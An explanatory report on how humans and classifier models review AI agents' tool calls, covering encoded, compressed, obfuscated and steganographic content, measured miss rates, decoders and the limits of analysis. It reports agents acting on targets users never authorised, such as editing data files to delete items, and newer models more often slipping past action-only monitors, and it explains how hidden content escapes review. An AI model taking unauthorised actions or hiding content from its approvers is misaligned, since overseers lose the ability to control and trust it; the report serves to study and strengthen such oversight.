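# Encoded and Hidden Content in AI Agent Actions: What Human Approvers Can and Cannot Review

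## What an approver sees and what an action does

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a mail account. It requests one action at a time, and each request, with its arguments, is a tool call. A tool call can delete files, send data to a stranger or change a live system, which is why many agents need permission before some of their calls run. The approver is whoever gives that permission, either a person or a second model standing in for one. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the design of the approval prompt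 to each application.

Approval protects only if the approver can tell what a tool call does. If its content is encoded, compressed, split across several calls or hidden in ordinary prose, the approver may be approving something other than what they think. An attacker can cause this by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection), by tampering with a tool, or by corrupting the model itself. Often there is no attacker. Agents compress files for the same routine reasons people do, so an unreadable block of characters is weak evidence of bad intent.

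### One tool call from request to result

The manual for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows an ordinary approval prompt for the command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests.

As Anthropic's *Bash tool* explains, the model replies with a structured block that contains the command, and the application around the model runs it. Claude Code first compares the command with the user's rules in this order: rules that deny, rules that force a question, and rules that allow. It also runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking. `npm test` isn't in that set. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the person to approve any other command that no rule covers.

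The agent now waits for an answer, and the pause can last indefinitely, according to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers building their own agents. The person sees the heading "Bash command" (Bash is the program that interprets typed commands), the words "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. They can answer yes, yes without being asked again for commands of this form, yes with a switch to automatic review, or no.

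If the person approves the command, the application runs it and sends the output back to the model, which either requests another call or finishes. If the person refuses, the command doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason if the person gave one. Developers can also have the application change the command after approval but before it runs, for instance to confine it to a safe folder. The model receives the result but isn't told about the change.

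In automatic review, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic calls this model the classifier, and it is the default approver for interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code. Wang and colleagues' remark that no deployed system relies on a model alone to judge safety is therefore out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common to have a language model review an agent's tool calls and block harmful ones.

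A classifier and a human approver see different information. Claude Code sends its classifier the call to be judged, along with the user's messages, the agent's earlier calls (other than simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. It removes the results those calls returned, so hostile text in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier may have to judge a command that uses a file without seeing what the agent found in that file.

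### Description, command and effect

An approver may see three things. The description is the agent's account of the action in plain words, here "Run the test suite". The command is the exact text the application will run, `npm test`. The effect is what happens to files, accounts and networks as a result.

The model writes both the description and the command, so the two can differ. They are separate fields of one request, and the description does not affect what runs. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, treats this as the central flaw of current approval prompts, because the agent under review describes its own actions. A hostile agent can lie in the description, and an honest one can make a mistake or summarise five steps by naming only the most important. Weng's complaint is a little too strong for the prompt above, which prints the literal command under the description.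 A reader who knows the command line can check the description against the command, but not against anything the command doesn't show.

An approver who sees only `npm test` can't tell what it will do. According to the npm manual, it runs whatever command the project's settings file lists under "test". In the manual's example, that command is `node test.js`, which runs a second file. To find out what will happen, the approver has to open both files. If a colleague or the agent edits either one, the approval prompt still looks the same.

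Standing permissions widen the gap between what an approver sees and what an action does. When a user chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule based on the command's text that also applies in later sessions in the same project. If the command runs tests, the user has also approved running test files that nobody has written yet.

Different commands can also have the same effect. Anthropic warns that its command rules match the text the agent writes, not the program that text runs, so a rule that blocks one form of a command doesn't stop the agent from running the same program another way. A command's effect can also depend on the state of the machine. For example, a command to delete a folder may identify it by a variable, a label whose value is set elsewhere. Without that value, neither a person nor a model can know which folder the command will delete.

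Nobody can list every effect of a command, since even a modest test run touches many files. An approver needs to know the effects that could justify refusing the command. Weng's list of these is workable: sending data to a network destination, running code fetched from the network, reading passwords or keys, causing destruction that can't be undone, gaining higher privileges, and writing outside the agent's permitted workspace.

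### Encoding, compression, encryption, obfuscation and steganography

These five words differ in whether anyone can reverse the transformation and whether anyone can see that the content is there, though people often use them all to mean "scrambled". A harmless sentence works well as an example.

Plain:

```
The tea is hot and the tea is sweet.
```

In base64:

```
VGhlIHRlYSBpcyBob3QgYW5kIHRoZSB0ZWEgaXMgc3dlZXQu
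```

Compressed, with each byte written as two hexadecimal digits:

```
0b c9 48 55 28 49 4d 54 c8 2c 56 c8 c8 2f 51
48 cc 4b 51 28 41 08 15 97 a7 a6 96 e8 01 00
```

Base64 is an encoding, a way of writing data in another alphabet by a public rule. It turns every three bytes into four characters drawn from a set of 64, mostly letters and digits, so the sentence grows from 36 characters to 48. People usually use it to send images and other non-text data through channels built for text. Decoding it requires no key and takes almost no time.

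Compression rewrites data to take up less space. The version above uses DEFLATE, the method inside ZIP and gzip files, and takes 30 bytes. Most of the saving comes from the repeated stretch "he tea is ", which the compressor replaces with an instruction to copy ten characters from nineteen places back. Anyone with standard software can restore the sentence exactly. To send those 30 bytes inside a text command, an agent would probably encode them in base64, and an approver who decoded only the base64 would get compressed bytes they still couldn't read.

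Encryption also makes text unreadable, but reversing it requires a key. An approver without the key can see that content is present but can't read it, however good their software is.

Obfuscation applies mainly to programs. It rewrites code so that it works the same but is harder to understand, for example by giving everything meaningless names or by assembling a word from fragments just before it is used. There is no key, and a patient analyst can often work out what the code does, though perhaps not what it originally looked like.

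Steganography hides the existence of a message. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* defines it, for language models, as encoding hidden information within text that seems benign.

| Technique | Can anyone reverse it? | Can anyone see that it is there? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Yes, by a public rule | Yes, as a rule |
| Compression | Yes, with standard software | Yes |
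| Encryption | No, only a holder of the key | Yes |
| Obfuscation | In part, with effort | Usually, because the code looks odd |
| Steganography | Only someone who knows the method, and sometimes a key | No, if it works |

Software's options depend on how the content was encoded or hidden. It can undo encoding and compression before it asks for approval. It can't undo encryption without the key, but it can report that the content is unreadable. If steganography succeeds, the software doesn't detect the hidden content, so it can't extract it or warn the approver. Content may also combine these techniques, as when someone encrypts a file and then writes the result in base64.

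### Four ways to lose sight of the content

In the simplest case, the call contains all the content, but the approver can't read it. A base64 block, for example, is complete and accurate but useless to nearly everyone looking at it. A very long command can be just as hard to review. Claude Code asks for approval whenever it can't fully parse a command, and always when the command exceeds 10,000 characters. This rule is cautious, but it leaves people to review the very commands that the software couldn't parse, some of them several pages long.

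Sometimes a call contains only part of the content an approver needs to review. In a harmless example from Anthropic's documentation for its command-line tool, the agent installs a library, writes a short script that fetches a joke from the internet, and runs the script, each in a separate call. An approver needs to have read the second call to know what the script contains, because the last call, `python fetch_joke.py`, gives only its file name. The library's code appears in none of the three calls because the installer downloads it from elsewhere.

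Innocent-looking text can also hide content. Suppose an agent asks to send an email about a meeting whose wording carries a second message for someone who knows how to extract it. The approver sees the complete email and understands every sentence, but doesn't see the second message. Weng's design for trustworthy approval prompts explicitly leaves such covert channels (ways of passing information through something not meant to carry it) to other defences.

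Finally, the display may misrepresent content that the approver could otherwise have read. The description may be false, harmless padding may push the important part of a command off the screen, or a file name may be misleading. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported variations of one such weakness in all six coding assistants the security company tested. The weakness involved symbolic links, which make one file path lead to another. In several of the tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, the agent had worked out that the file led to a sensitive location, but the prompt showed only the harmless name.

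Anthropic disputed the finding for Claude Code. The news site Forkast reported that the company considered it outside its threat model because users confirm that they trust a folder before starting a session there. The company had also added a warning about such links in February. The disagreement is about what the trust confirmation covers. Trusting a folder may be a sensible condition for starting work, but users can't know from that where a particular edit will be written.

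These cases can occur together. An agent can write an encoded script in one call and run it by name in another, so the approver sees the script in unreadable form in the first call and doesn't see its contents at all in the second.

### When an approval is informed

An approval is informed only if the approver could have refused for the right reason. One way to test this is to imagine that the same approval prompt had appeared for a harmful action. If nothing available to the approver would have been different, the approval was a guess, even if it turned out well.

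A right reason can be a detected danger, or it can be that nobody could establish what the action would do, provided the approver learns this before deciding. An action is opaque if the available analysis can't establish its effect, and an approver who accepts it after learning this takes a knowing risk. The failure to worry about is the silent pass, in which a consequential action goes through without the approver being shown that it is dangerous or opaque.

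Claude Code's classifier is a good example of refusing an action for the right reason. By default, it blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder when the target is a variable that isn't assigned anywhere in the conversation available to it, because that conversation doesn't show what the command would delete. The block clears if the user names the exact path, or if the agent writes the path into the command and tries again. By contrast, an approver who rejects everything in base64 will stop some attacks and a lot of ordinary work without learning anything about either.

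The standard is so demanding that even `npm test` fails it if the approver has only the prompt to go on, since the command looks the same whatever the test files contain. A large share of everyday approvals would also fail, though most are harmless. But approvers can also use what they already know. A developer who wrote the tests an hour ago and knows that nothing has changed them since has good grounds to approve the command that a stranger reading the same screen lacks.

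An accurate display isn't sufficient either, because an approver can refuse for the right reason only if the relevant fact appears in a form they can use. A network address may be enough for an administrator but mean nothing to someone who asked an agent to tidy up some invoices. Weng borrows the principle "what you see is what you sign" from digital signatures, and is careful to promise only that the display will be faithful, not that anyone will understand it.

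Approvers can use only the evidence available before an action. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines the broader notion of monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. That includes evidence that turns up afterwards. In Wiz's tests, Amazon Q Developer, one of the six assistants, wrote to the file system before offering an undo button, so the user had no chance to refuse, however clear the button's wording. Amazon has since fixed this behaviour.

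## How often people and automated classifiers catch dangerous actions

Most published measurements of approvers use plain-text commands, so they show how well approvers do when nothing is encoded. Two rates summarize the results. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that an approver allows, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that an approver blocks. Either rate means little without the other, because an approver can bring the miss rate to zero by refusing everything and the false alarm rate to zero by approving everything.

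### People at the approval prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announces a change to the setting in which the classifier replaces the person, reports the most direct test of human approvers. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, in which they worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

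The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention as prompts accumulate is called approval fatigue, and it fits older research on warnings and automation. Developers who work with coding agents usually get repeated permission requests while doing other work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of these developers, cites evidence that showing people a permission request doesn't ensure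 that they understand it, that people give repeated warnings less attention over time, and that they watch automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9%. The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when they have an opinion. Plans arrive rarely and describe in plain words something the user cares about, whereas a command is one of dozens that day. However, people reject plans for many reasons other than danger, and unsatisfactory plans are presumably far more common than dangerous commands.

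Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted their agents more often. Some of them may have shifted their attention from single commands to the direction of the work.

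### Danger behind a familiar name

The other large body of data on human approvers comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of the game. The average player missed a third of the threats. The players did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats.

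| Kind of threat | Share that players approved |
|---|---|
| Openly destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the machine, such as planted scheduled tasks | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading credentials the task doesn't need | 35.0% |

Players did best when the command itself looked alarming. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. Like `npm test`, this command only names a script, and in the game that script sent a report to an outside server. Players missed the game's three commands of this kind in 52.5% of 9,482 decisions, compared with 28.4% for the other exfiltration-style threats (sending data out without permission).

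The game showed the script's text in the agent's history log, just above the approval prompt, so a player who read the log had the information needed to refuse it. Wauters concludes that players may not have read the log closely. Some may also have read it and seen nothing wrong, since the script did the harmless analysis its name described as well as sending the data. The near doubling of the miss rate is only a rough guide, because it is based on three commands, which differ from the other threats in more than their names. But it does show that putting the content somewhere on the screen isn't enough to ensure that players catch it.

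The players also blocked safe commands. They blocked one that pointed the project at a company's internal package server 59% of the time, and a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

Players split almost evenly on a command that prints the contents of the shell's startup file, with 45.9% approving it. Some developers keep passwords and keys in that file and others don't, so players couldn't tell whether the command would expose secrets, however carefully they read it.

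### How the classifier decides

Most actions never reach Claude Code's classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because version control records the changes and people can review them later. Shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and most other actions go to the classifier. In auto mode, Claude Code also sets aside any of the user's earlier permission rules that it recognises as broad enough to allow arbitrary programs to run, including rules for commands like `npm run`, so an earlier "don't ask again" shouldn't let such a command skip the classifier.

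The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model gets the same material again and is told to reason carefully before deciding. The second stage is meant to allow harmless actions that the first stage flagged, but it also allows some dangerous ones.

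Besides the results of earlier calls, Claude Code withholds the agent's own prose from both stages, including the description that a human approver would see above the command. For the earlier test run, the classifier would get `npm test` but not "Run the test suite". Anthropic removes this text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed.

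When the company also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. It didn't have the users' messages, which are the only direct evidence of what they authorised.

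The classifier's instructions are to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. When an agent writes a script in one call and runs it in the next, the classifier still has the script's full text and can evaluate it before allowing it to run. The same applies to a script that assembles a shell command from pieces.

This works only for text that the agent wrote. If the script was already in the project or came from the internet, the classifier would receive `npm run analyze` and little else, leaving it worse off than Wauters's players. Anthropic knowingly accepts a related limitation. If an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. By August, the company had begun to give the classifier selected facts about the agent's environment, such as whether an upload's destination is public and whether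 a destructive command would discard unsaved changes.

### What the classifier misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published a false alarm rate measured on its employees' ordinary work and miss rates measured on two collections of dangerous actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
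| Real actions beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts at exfiltration | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the recorded history of the code. A decoder or clearer display wouldn't have prevented those misses, because the action was already legible and the uncertainty was about what the user had meant.

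The synthetic cases are the closest of the three to hidden content. Anthropic notes that many of the 1,000 used obfuscation, but it published no separate miss rate for those. If half of the cases were obfuscated, for example, their miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 11.4%, depending on how many of the 57 misses were among them.

Results on synthetic cases also depend heavily on how the cases are generated. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the generation method. This is a reason to treat both the 5.7% figure and a later result with caution. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks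 fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that Anthropic did more than fix the specific cases it had been shown.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), working outside the company, found a much higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or scope often wasn't. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a computing cluster where several jobs have similar names and some belong to other people. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were on targets the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

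Some of those never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows an agent to edit files inside the project without a check. The agent made such edits in 93 of the 253 cases, and 51 of them were unauthorised. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored items, it often edited the data file that listed them, which had the same effect. Nothing suggests that it was trying to evade anything. Of the 160 actions it did evaluate, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

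Ji and colleagues say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the right decision depended on who owned which job, which a command rarely shows. Cancelling the wrong person's job takes one short, ordinary command. The results also describe the classifier as it was in April. A language model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Even so, the test fairly illustrates a weakness of the classifier, which is much better at recognising generally dangerous actions than at working out whether the user wanted an action done to a particular target.

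### When the harm is inside a file

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well approvers handle harm that lies in an existing script or program. In each of its 102 tasks, a user asks an agent to run a tool from the project, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver who looks only at the request and command cannot tell the two apart.

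With no approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% did, and it blocked 3.9% of the matching safe tasks. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so they tested Anthropic's design with different models. A better classifier model might have requested the contents of more of the tools, but it would still have had to judge many commands whose text didn't reveal whether they were dangerous.

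A stricter approver reduces harm but also blocks many safe actions. When Wu and colleagues gave their own approver the full conversation and no evidence about effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, mostly because it couldn't tell whether they were safe. The same approver did far better with a report of what the command had done in an isolated copy of the project, blocking only 1.0% of the safe twins.

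Without evidence about effects, the strict approver let harm happen in 7 of 26 tasks where the harmful step sat in a Makefile, a common file that lists build commands, but in only 1 of 24 where the tool was a compiled program, which nobody can read as text. The samples are tiny and no people took part, but the result fits what Wauters saw in his players, who were least suspicious of ordinary project commands. Approvers may be more suspicious of something visibly unreadable than of a familiar name.

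### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

The practical effect of these rates depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an organisation's agents produce 10,000 approval prompts, and 10 of the proposed actions are dangerous. The figure of 10 is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple. The table applies each measured rate to this example, rounding the number of dangerous actions to one decimal place.

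| Approver and source of the rate | Dangerous actions let through, of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 8.6 | Not published |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 9.5 | Not published |
| Wauters's players, on threats behind a script name | 5.3 | No overall rate published |
| Classifier, Anthropic's 52 real cases | 1.7 | 40 |
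| Classifier, commands shown to Anthropic's testers | 1.1 | Not published |
| Classifier, Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 7.0 | about 3,190 |

The bottom row shows how much the results of the same kind of classifier can change when the work changes. It would be an unrealistic forecast for ordinary work, because few working days consist entirely of ambiguous requests.

At the rates from March, the classifier would stop about 8 dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six of its blocks would be mistakes. Even a good classifier can make mostly mistaken blocks here, because harmless actions are so common that a very low false alarm rate still produces more false alarms than catches. If a third of the commands were threats, as in Wauters's game, about 99% of the blocks would be correct at the same rates.

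These mistakes do fairly little harm in Claude Code, because a blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The application calls in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Human approval takes a lot of time even when nobody makes a mistake. At five seconds a prompt, 10,000 prompts take almost fourteen hours, and well before the end the approver has reviewed as many prompts as Anthropic's testers had when they were catching one dangerous command in twenty.

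This calculation assumes that the ten dangerous actions are unrelated, but in practice they may well be connected. An agent that misunderstands which jobs it may cancel can make the same error ten times, and a classifier that accepts the first will probably accept the rest. An attacker who finds one kind of action that passes will use it again. An average of 1.7 misses could therefore reflect many weeks with few or no misses and one week with many.

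### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was announcing a new default when it published the August study. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but parts of the design favour the classifier. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which suits an approver with written rules about dangerous commands. Anthropic also reported no false alarm rate for the classifier or the testers. There is no substitute figure for the testers, and the classifier's 0.4% from March is only a partial one because it comes from different actions and an earlier version.

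The testers probably did worse than developers would at their own desks, because they had no history with the project and nothing to lose if the files or the imaginary machine were damaged. On the other hand, developers who have used an agent every day for months have seen far more than 50 prompts, which may make them less attentive. Wauters's players were told to expect attacks, but they were also under time pressure. They still missed a third of the threats, so it is hard to dismiss the general finding that people miss dangerous actions as a product of Anthropic's design. However, the exact figure of 13.6% can't be taken as the rate for a careful engineer reviewing a change to a live system.

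Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March, it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the other studies, this comparison draws on actual work. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier things.

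The same announcement includes a prompt injection test that provides little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With no approver, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models.

The evidence favours the classifier over a tired person when the danger is visible in the command, but neither when the danger depends on who owns a file or what a script contains. Newer models may also be harder for a classifier to catch. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

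### Reading code that resists reading

All of these approvers worked mainly with text they could read, and skilled readers rely heavily on names. A programmer who sees a function called `save_report` can guess what it does and check the details against that guess. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), a paper on research methods, describes how experimenters have obfuscated variable names to remove this help, so that readers have to build up the meaning from the syntax, piece by piece.

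Approvers can miss a dangerous script whether its names are intact or scrambled. Intact names make the script quick to read, but a name such as `analyze` can mislead the approver about what the code does. If the names are scrambled, the approver has to work through the code slowly in the middle of another task, for a prompt that is probably harmless.

Researchers have studied how people cope with obfuscated code for well over a decade. Ceccato and colleagues published an experimental assessment in 2009 and later a family of experiments, and *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) examines the same question. Such studies could show how much harder a given transformation makes a program to understand, but their results don't apply directly to approval. Participants know that their task is to understand the code, whereas an approver can press yes at any moment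 without understanding it.

Base64 is a more extreme case because it leaves readers no names or syntax to work from, so testing comprehension would have little point. The important question is what people do when they can't read an action, but none of these studies reports how often people approve encoded ones. Anthropic's testers saw visibly dangerous commands, and Wauters's published categories don't include encoded commands.

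The unreadable block might alarm people, leading them to catch more attacks but also refuse a good deal of routine work, much as the strict approver in Wu and colleagues' experiment did with compiled programs. Or they might approve it as they do other commands. The second seems more likely for someone fifty prompts into a session, since people at that point approved 95% of visibly dangerous commands. A simple experiment could test this by showing different people dangerous or harmless commands, either in plain text or encoded, and counting the refusals in all four groups. The harmless encoded commands would be needed to distinguish approvers who understood a command from those who refused it only because it was encoded.

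## Encoded, compressed and encrypted content: what can be recovered before approval

Software can often decode an encoded command and show the result in the approval prompt, so approvers don't have to judge the encoded version. How much the software can recover depends on the kind of content and the time it has.

### The decoding loop

A decoder looks for a format it recognises, decodes the content, inspects the result, and repeats the process on it. It stops when it finds nothing more to decode or reaches a limit.

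The earlier sentence about tea makes a short example. Compressed and then written in base64, it looks like this:

```
C8lIVShJTVTILFbIyC9RSMxLUShBCBWXp6aW6AEA
```

On the first pass, the decoder finds 40 characters, all from the base64 alphabet, and turns them into 30 bytes. The bytes aren't readable text, so on the second pass it tries DEFLATE and gets "The tea is hot and the tea is sweet." On the third pass it finds no further format and stops. The software checks the result of each pass for dangerous commands or, if the data is about to leave the system, for matches with confidential records. It checks after every pass, not only the last, because one layer may contain a readable command next to another encoded block.

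Recognising a format involves some guesswork. A gzip file starts with fixed marker bytes, but base64 has no marker, and neither does the bare DEFLATE data above. Even the word `test` in `npm test` is valid base64, which decodes to three meaningless bytes. Review software therefore has to keep the original alongside each decoded version and select the one that makes sense. The command itself is often the best clue. If it passes a block to a base64 decoder, the machine will decode that block as base64.

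According to Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware*, antivirus makers first searched scripts for known text, then learned to join text that malware authors had split up, and then to decode base64. Most engines don't reverse even simple ciphers written into a script. Instead, they look for signs that the script has been disguised, which causes false alarms when harmless scripts use similar techniques.

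### Where the loop should stop

A decoder needs limits on depth, size and time. Each layer can contain another, so without a depth limit the decoder might have to unwrap as many layers as someone chose to add. Size matters because DEFLATE can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a one-megabyte file can unpack to about a gigabyte.

Recovery time matters most for obfuscated programs. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) cites an older experiment with a solver, a tool that works out which conditions in a program can be true. The solver took about 7.5 seconds on a program before obfuscation and about 438 seconds afterwards. An approver might wait seven minutes to review one important action, but not to review every tool call.

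No single limit is right for all systems, since higher limits take more time and memory and lower ones leave more content unread. How the software behaves when it reaches a limit matters more. A safe system treats the unread content as opaque, holds the action, and shows the approver how far it got, for example that it decoded a base64 block and found an archive too large to unpack. If the software checks only the part it could read and then reports no danger, the rest passes without the approver knowing it was unchecked. The same applies to damaged archives and unknown formats. The analyser in Weng's design for approval prompts also needs a rule for these cases.

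### What entropy can reveal

Software can often tell that data is packed or encrypted before it knows how to open it. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which depends on how evenly the data uses its symbols:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one symbol's share of the data, the sum covers every symbol that occurs, and the result is in bits per symbol. Data that repeats a single symbol scores zero. The score is highest when all possible symbols are equally common, and this maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible symbols. It is 6 bits per character for base64, which has 64 characters, and 8 bits for a byte, which has 256 possible values. A fair test compares each score with the maximum for its own symbol set, because a base64 block of random data would look unremarkable on the 8-bit scale.

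The tea sentence has an entropy of 3.3 bits per character, since it has eight spaces and six e's but only one w. Its 30-byte compressed form has 4.5 bits per byte, close to the limit of 4.9 for 30 bytes that are all different. Entropy is a poor test for short blocks because a sample needs at least 256 bytes to reach the maximum of 8 bits per byte.

Compression raises entropy by removing repetition, and encryption raises it by making data look random. *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021) measured 10,000 file fragments and found that the entropy scores of ZIP, RAR, JPEG and MP3 data overlapped with those of data encrypted with AES-256, a standard cipher. A high score could therefore come from either a holiday photo or an encrypted customer database.

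The first bytes of a file are more informative, because many compressed formats begin with markers and tables. *Differential Area Analysis for Ransomware Attack Detection within Mixed File Datasets* (2021) found that short header fragments had an average entropy of about five for encrypted files and four for compressed ones, although gzip files were an exception. This difference can help a decoder choose its next step, but it doesn't show what the file contains. Low entropy doesn't show that a command is safe either, since `npm run analyze`, which nearly two-thirds of Wauters's players approved, is plain text.

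### What software can and can't recover

Decoding or ordinary decompression recovers the exact original, so an approver can rely on the result as much as on text that was never encoded. The contents of a password-protected archive are encrypted as well as compressed, so recovering them also requires the password.

Obfuscated code is usually recoverable with effort. One common method, control-flow flattening, cuts a program into blocks and sends every step through a central switch, which hides the order in which the blocks run. Another method adds false branches whose conditions always give the same result. For example, x(x + 1) is even for every integer x, but an analyser has to prove this before it can ignore the branch for odd results.

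*Breaking the Seal* (hasherezade, 2026) describes software that the security company Check Point built to recover the compiled and obfuscated JavaScript of one family of cryptocurrency-stealing malware without running it. Check Point had been tracking this malware since early 2025. That much work makes sense for investigating a long-running criminal operation, but hardly for reviewing one tool call.

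Encrypted content cannot be recovered without the key. The software can still report the content's size, its destination and which program produced it. It can also check whether the key is available, since a script that decrypts part of itself has to contain the key or get it from somewhere.

Some compiled programs are just as opaque in practice. Software can list a program's machine instructions, but compilation removes most of the names and structure that would explain them. The program may also be too large to analyse in time, or its behaviour may depend on data it receives only after it starts.

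Blocking all unreadable content isn't practical. Package installers download compressed archives. Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows* explains how to set up encrypted event logs with a base64-encoded certificate, so a ban on both encryption and base64 would block a security measure. Companies also obfuscate programs to protect their intellectual property, as *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) points out.

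### Why some programs defeat every analyser

Better tools will make more programs readable, but no tool can determine what every program does. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do (Rice's theorem).

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files. If one could, someone could take any harmless calculation and add an instruction at the end that deletes the files. The new program would delete them only if the calculation finished, so the checker's answer would show whether it finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Rice's theorem is about the results a program computes, but this argument extends it to effects on files.

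Under the theorem, an analyser can still be right about every program it judges if it can answer "can't tell" about the others. Many useful programs are easy to judge, and an analyser can also be cautious and reject some harmless ones. But any analyser that never answers "can't tell" must sometimes be wrong, whether it is a person, a language model or an antivirus engine. Some actions will therefore stay opaque however much an organisation spends on analysis, and an approval system needs a way to report them.

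An approver also needs to know only what the program will do this time, on this machine and with these files, which is a narrower question than the one Rice's theorem addresses. Software can often determine this by running the program in an isolated copy of the environment with a time limit, as Wu and colleagues did. The result covers only that run, and the program may behave differently if its data or environment changes.

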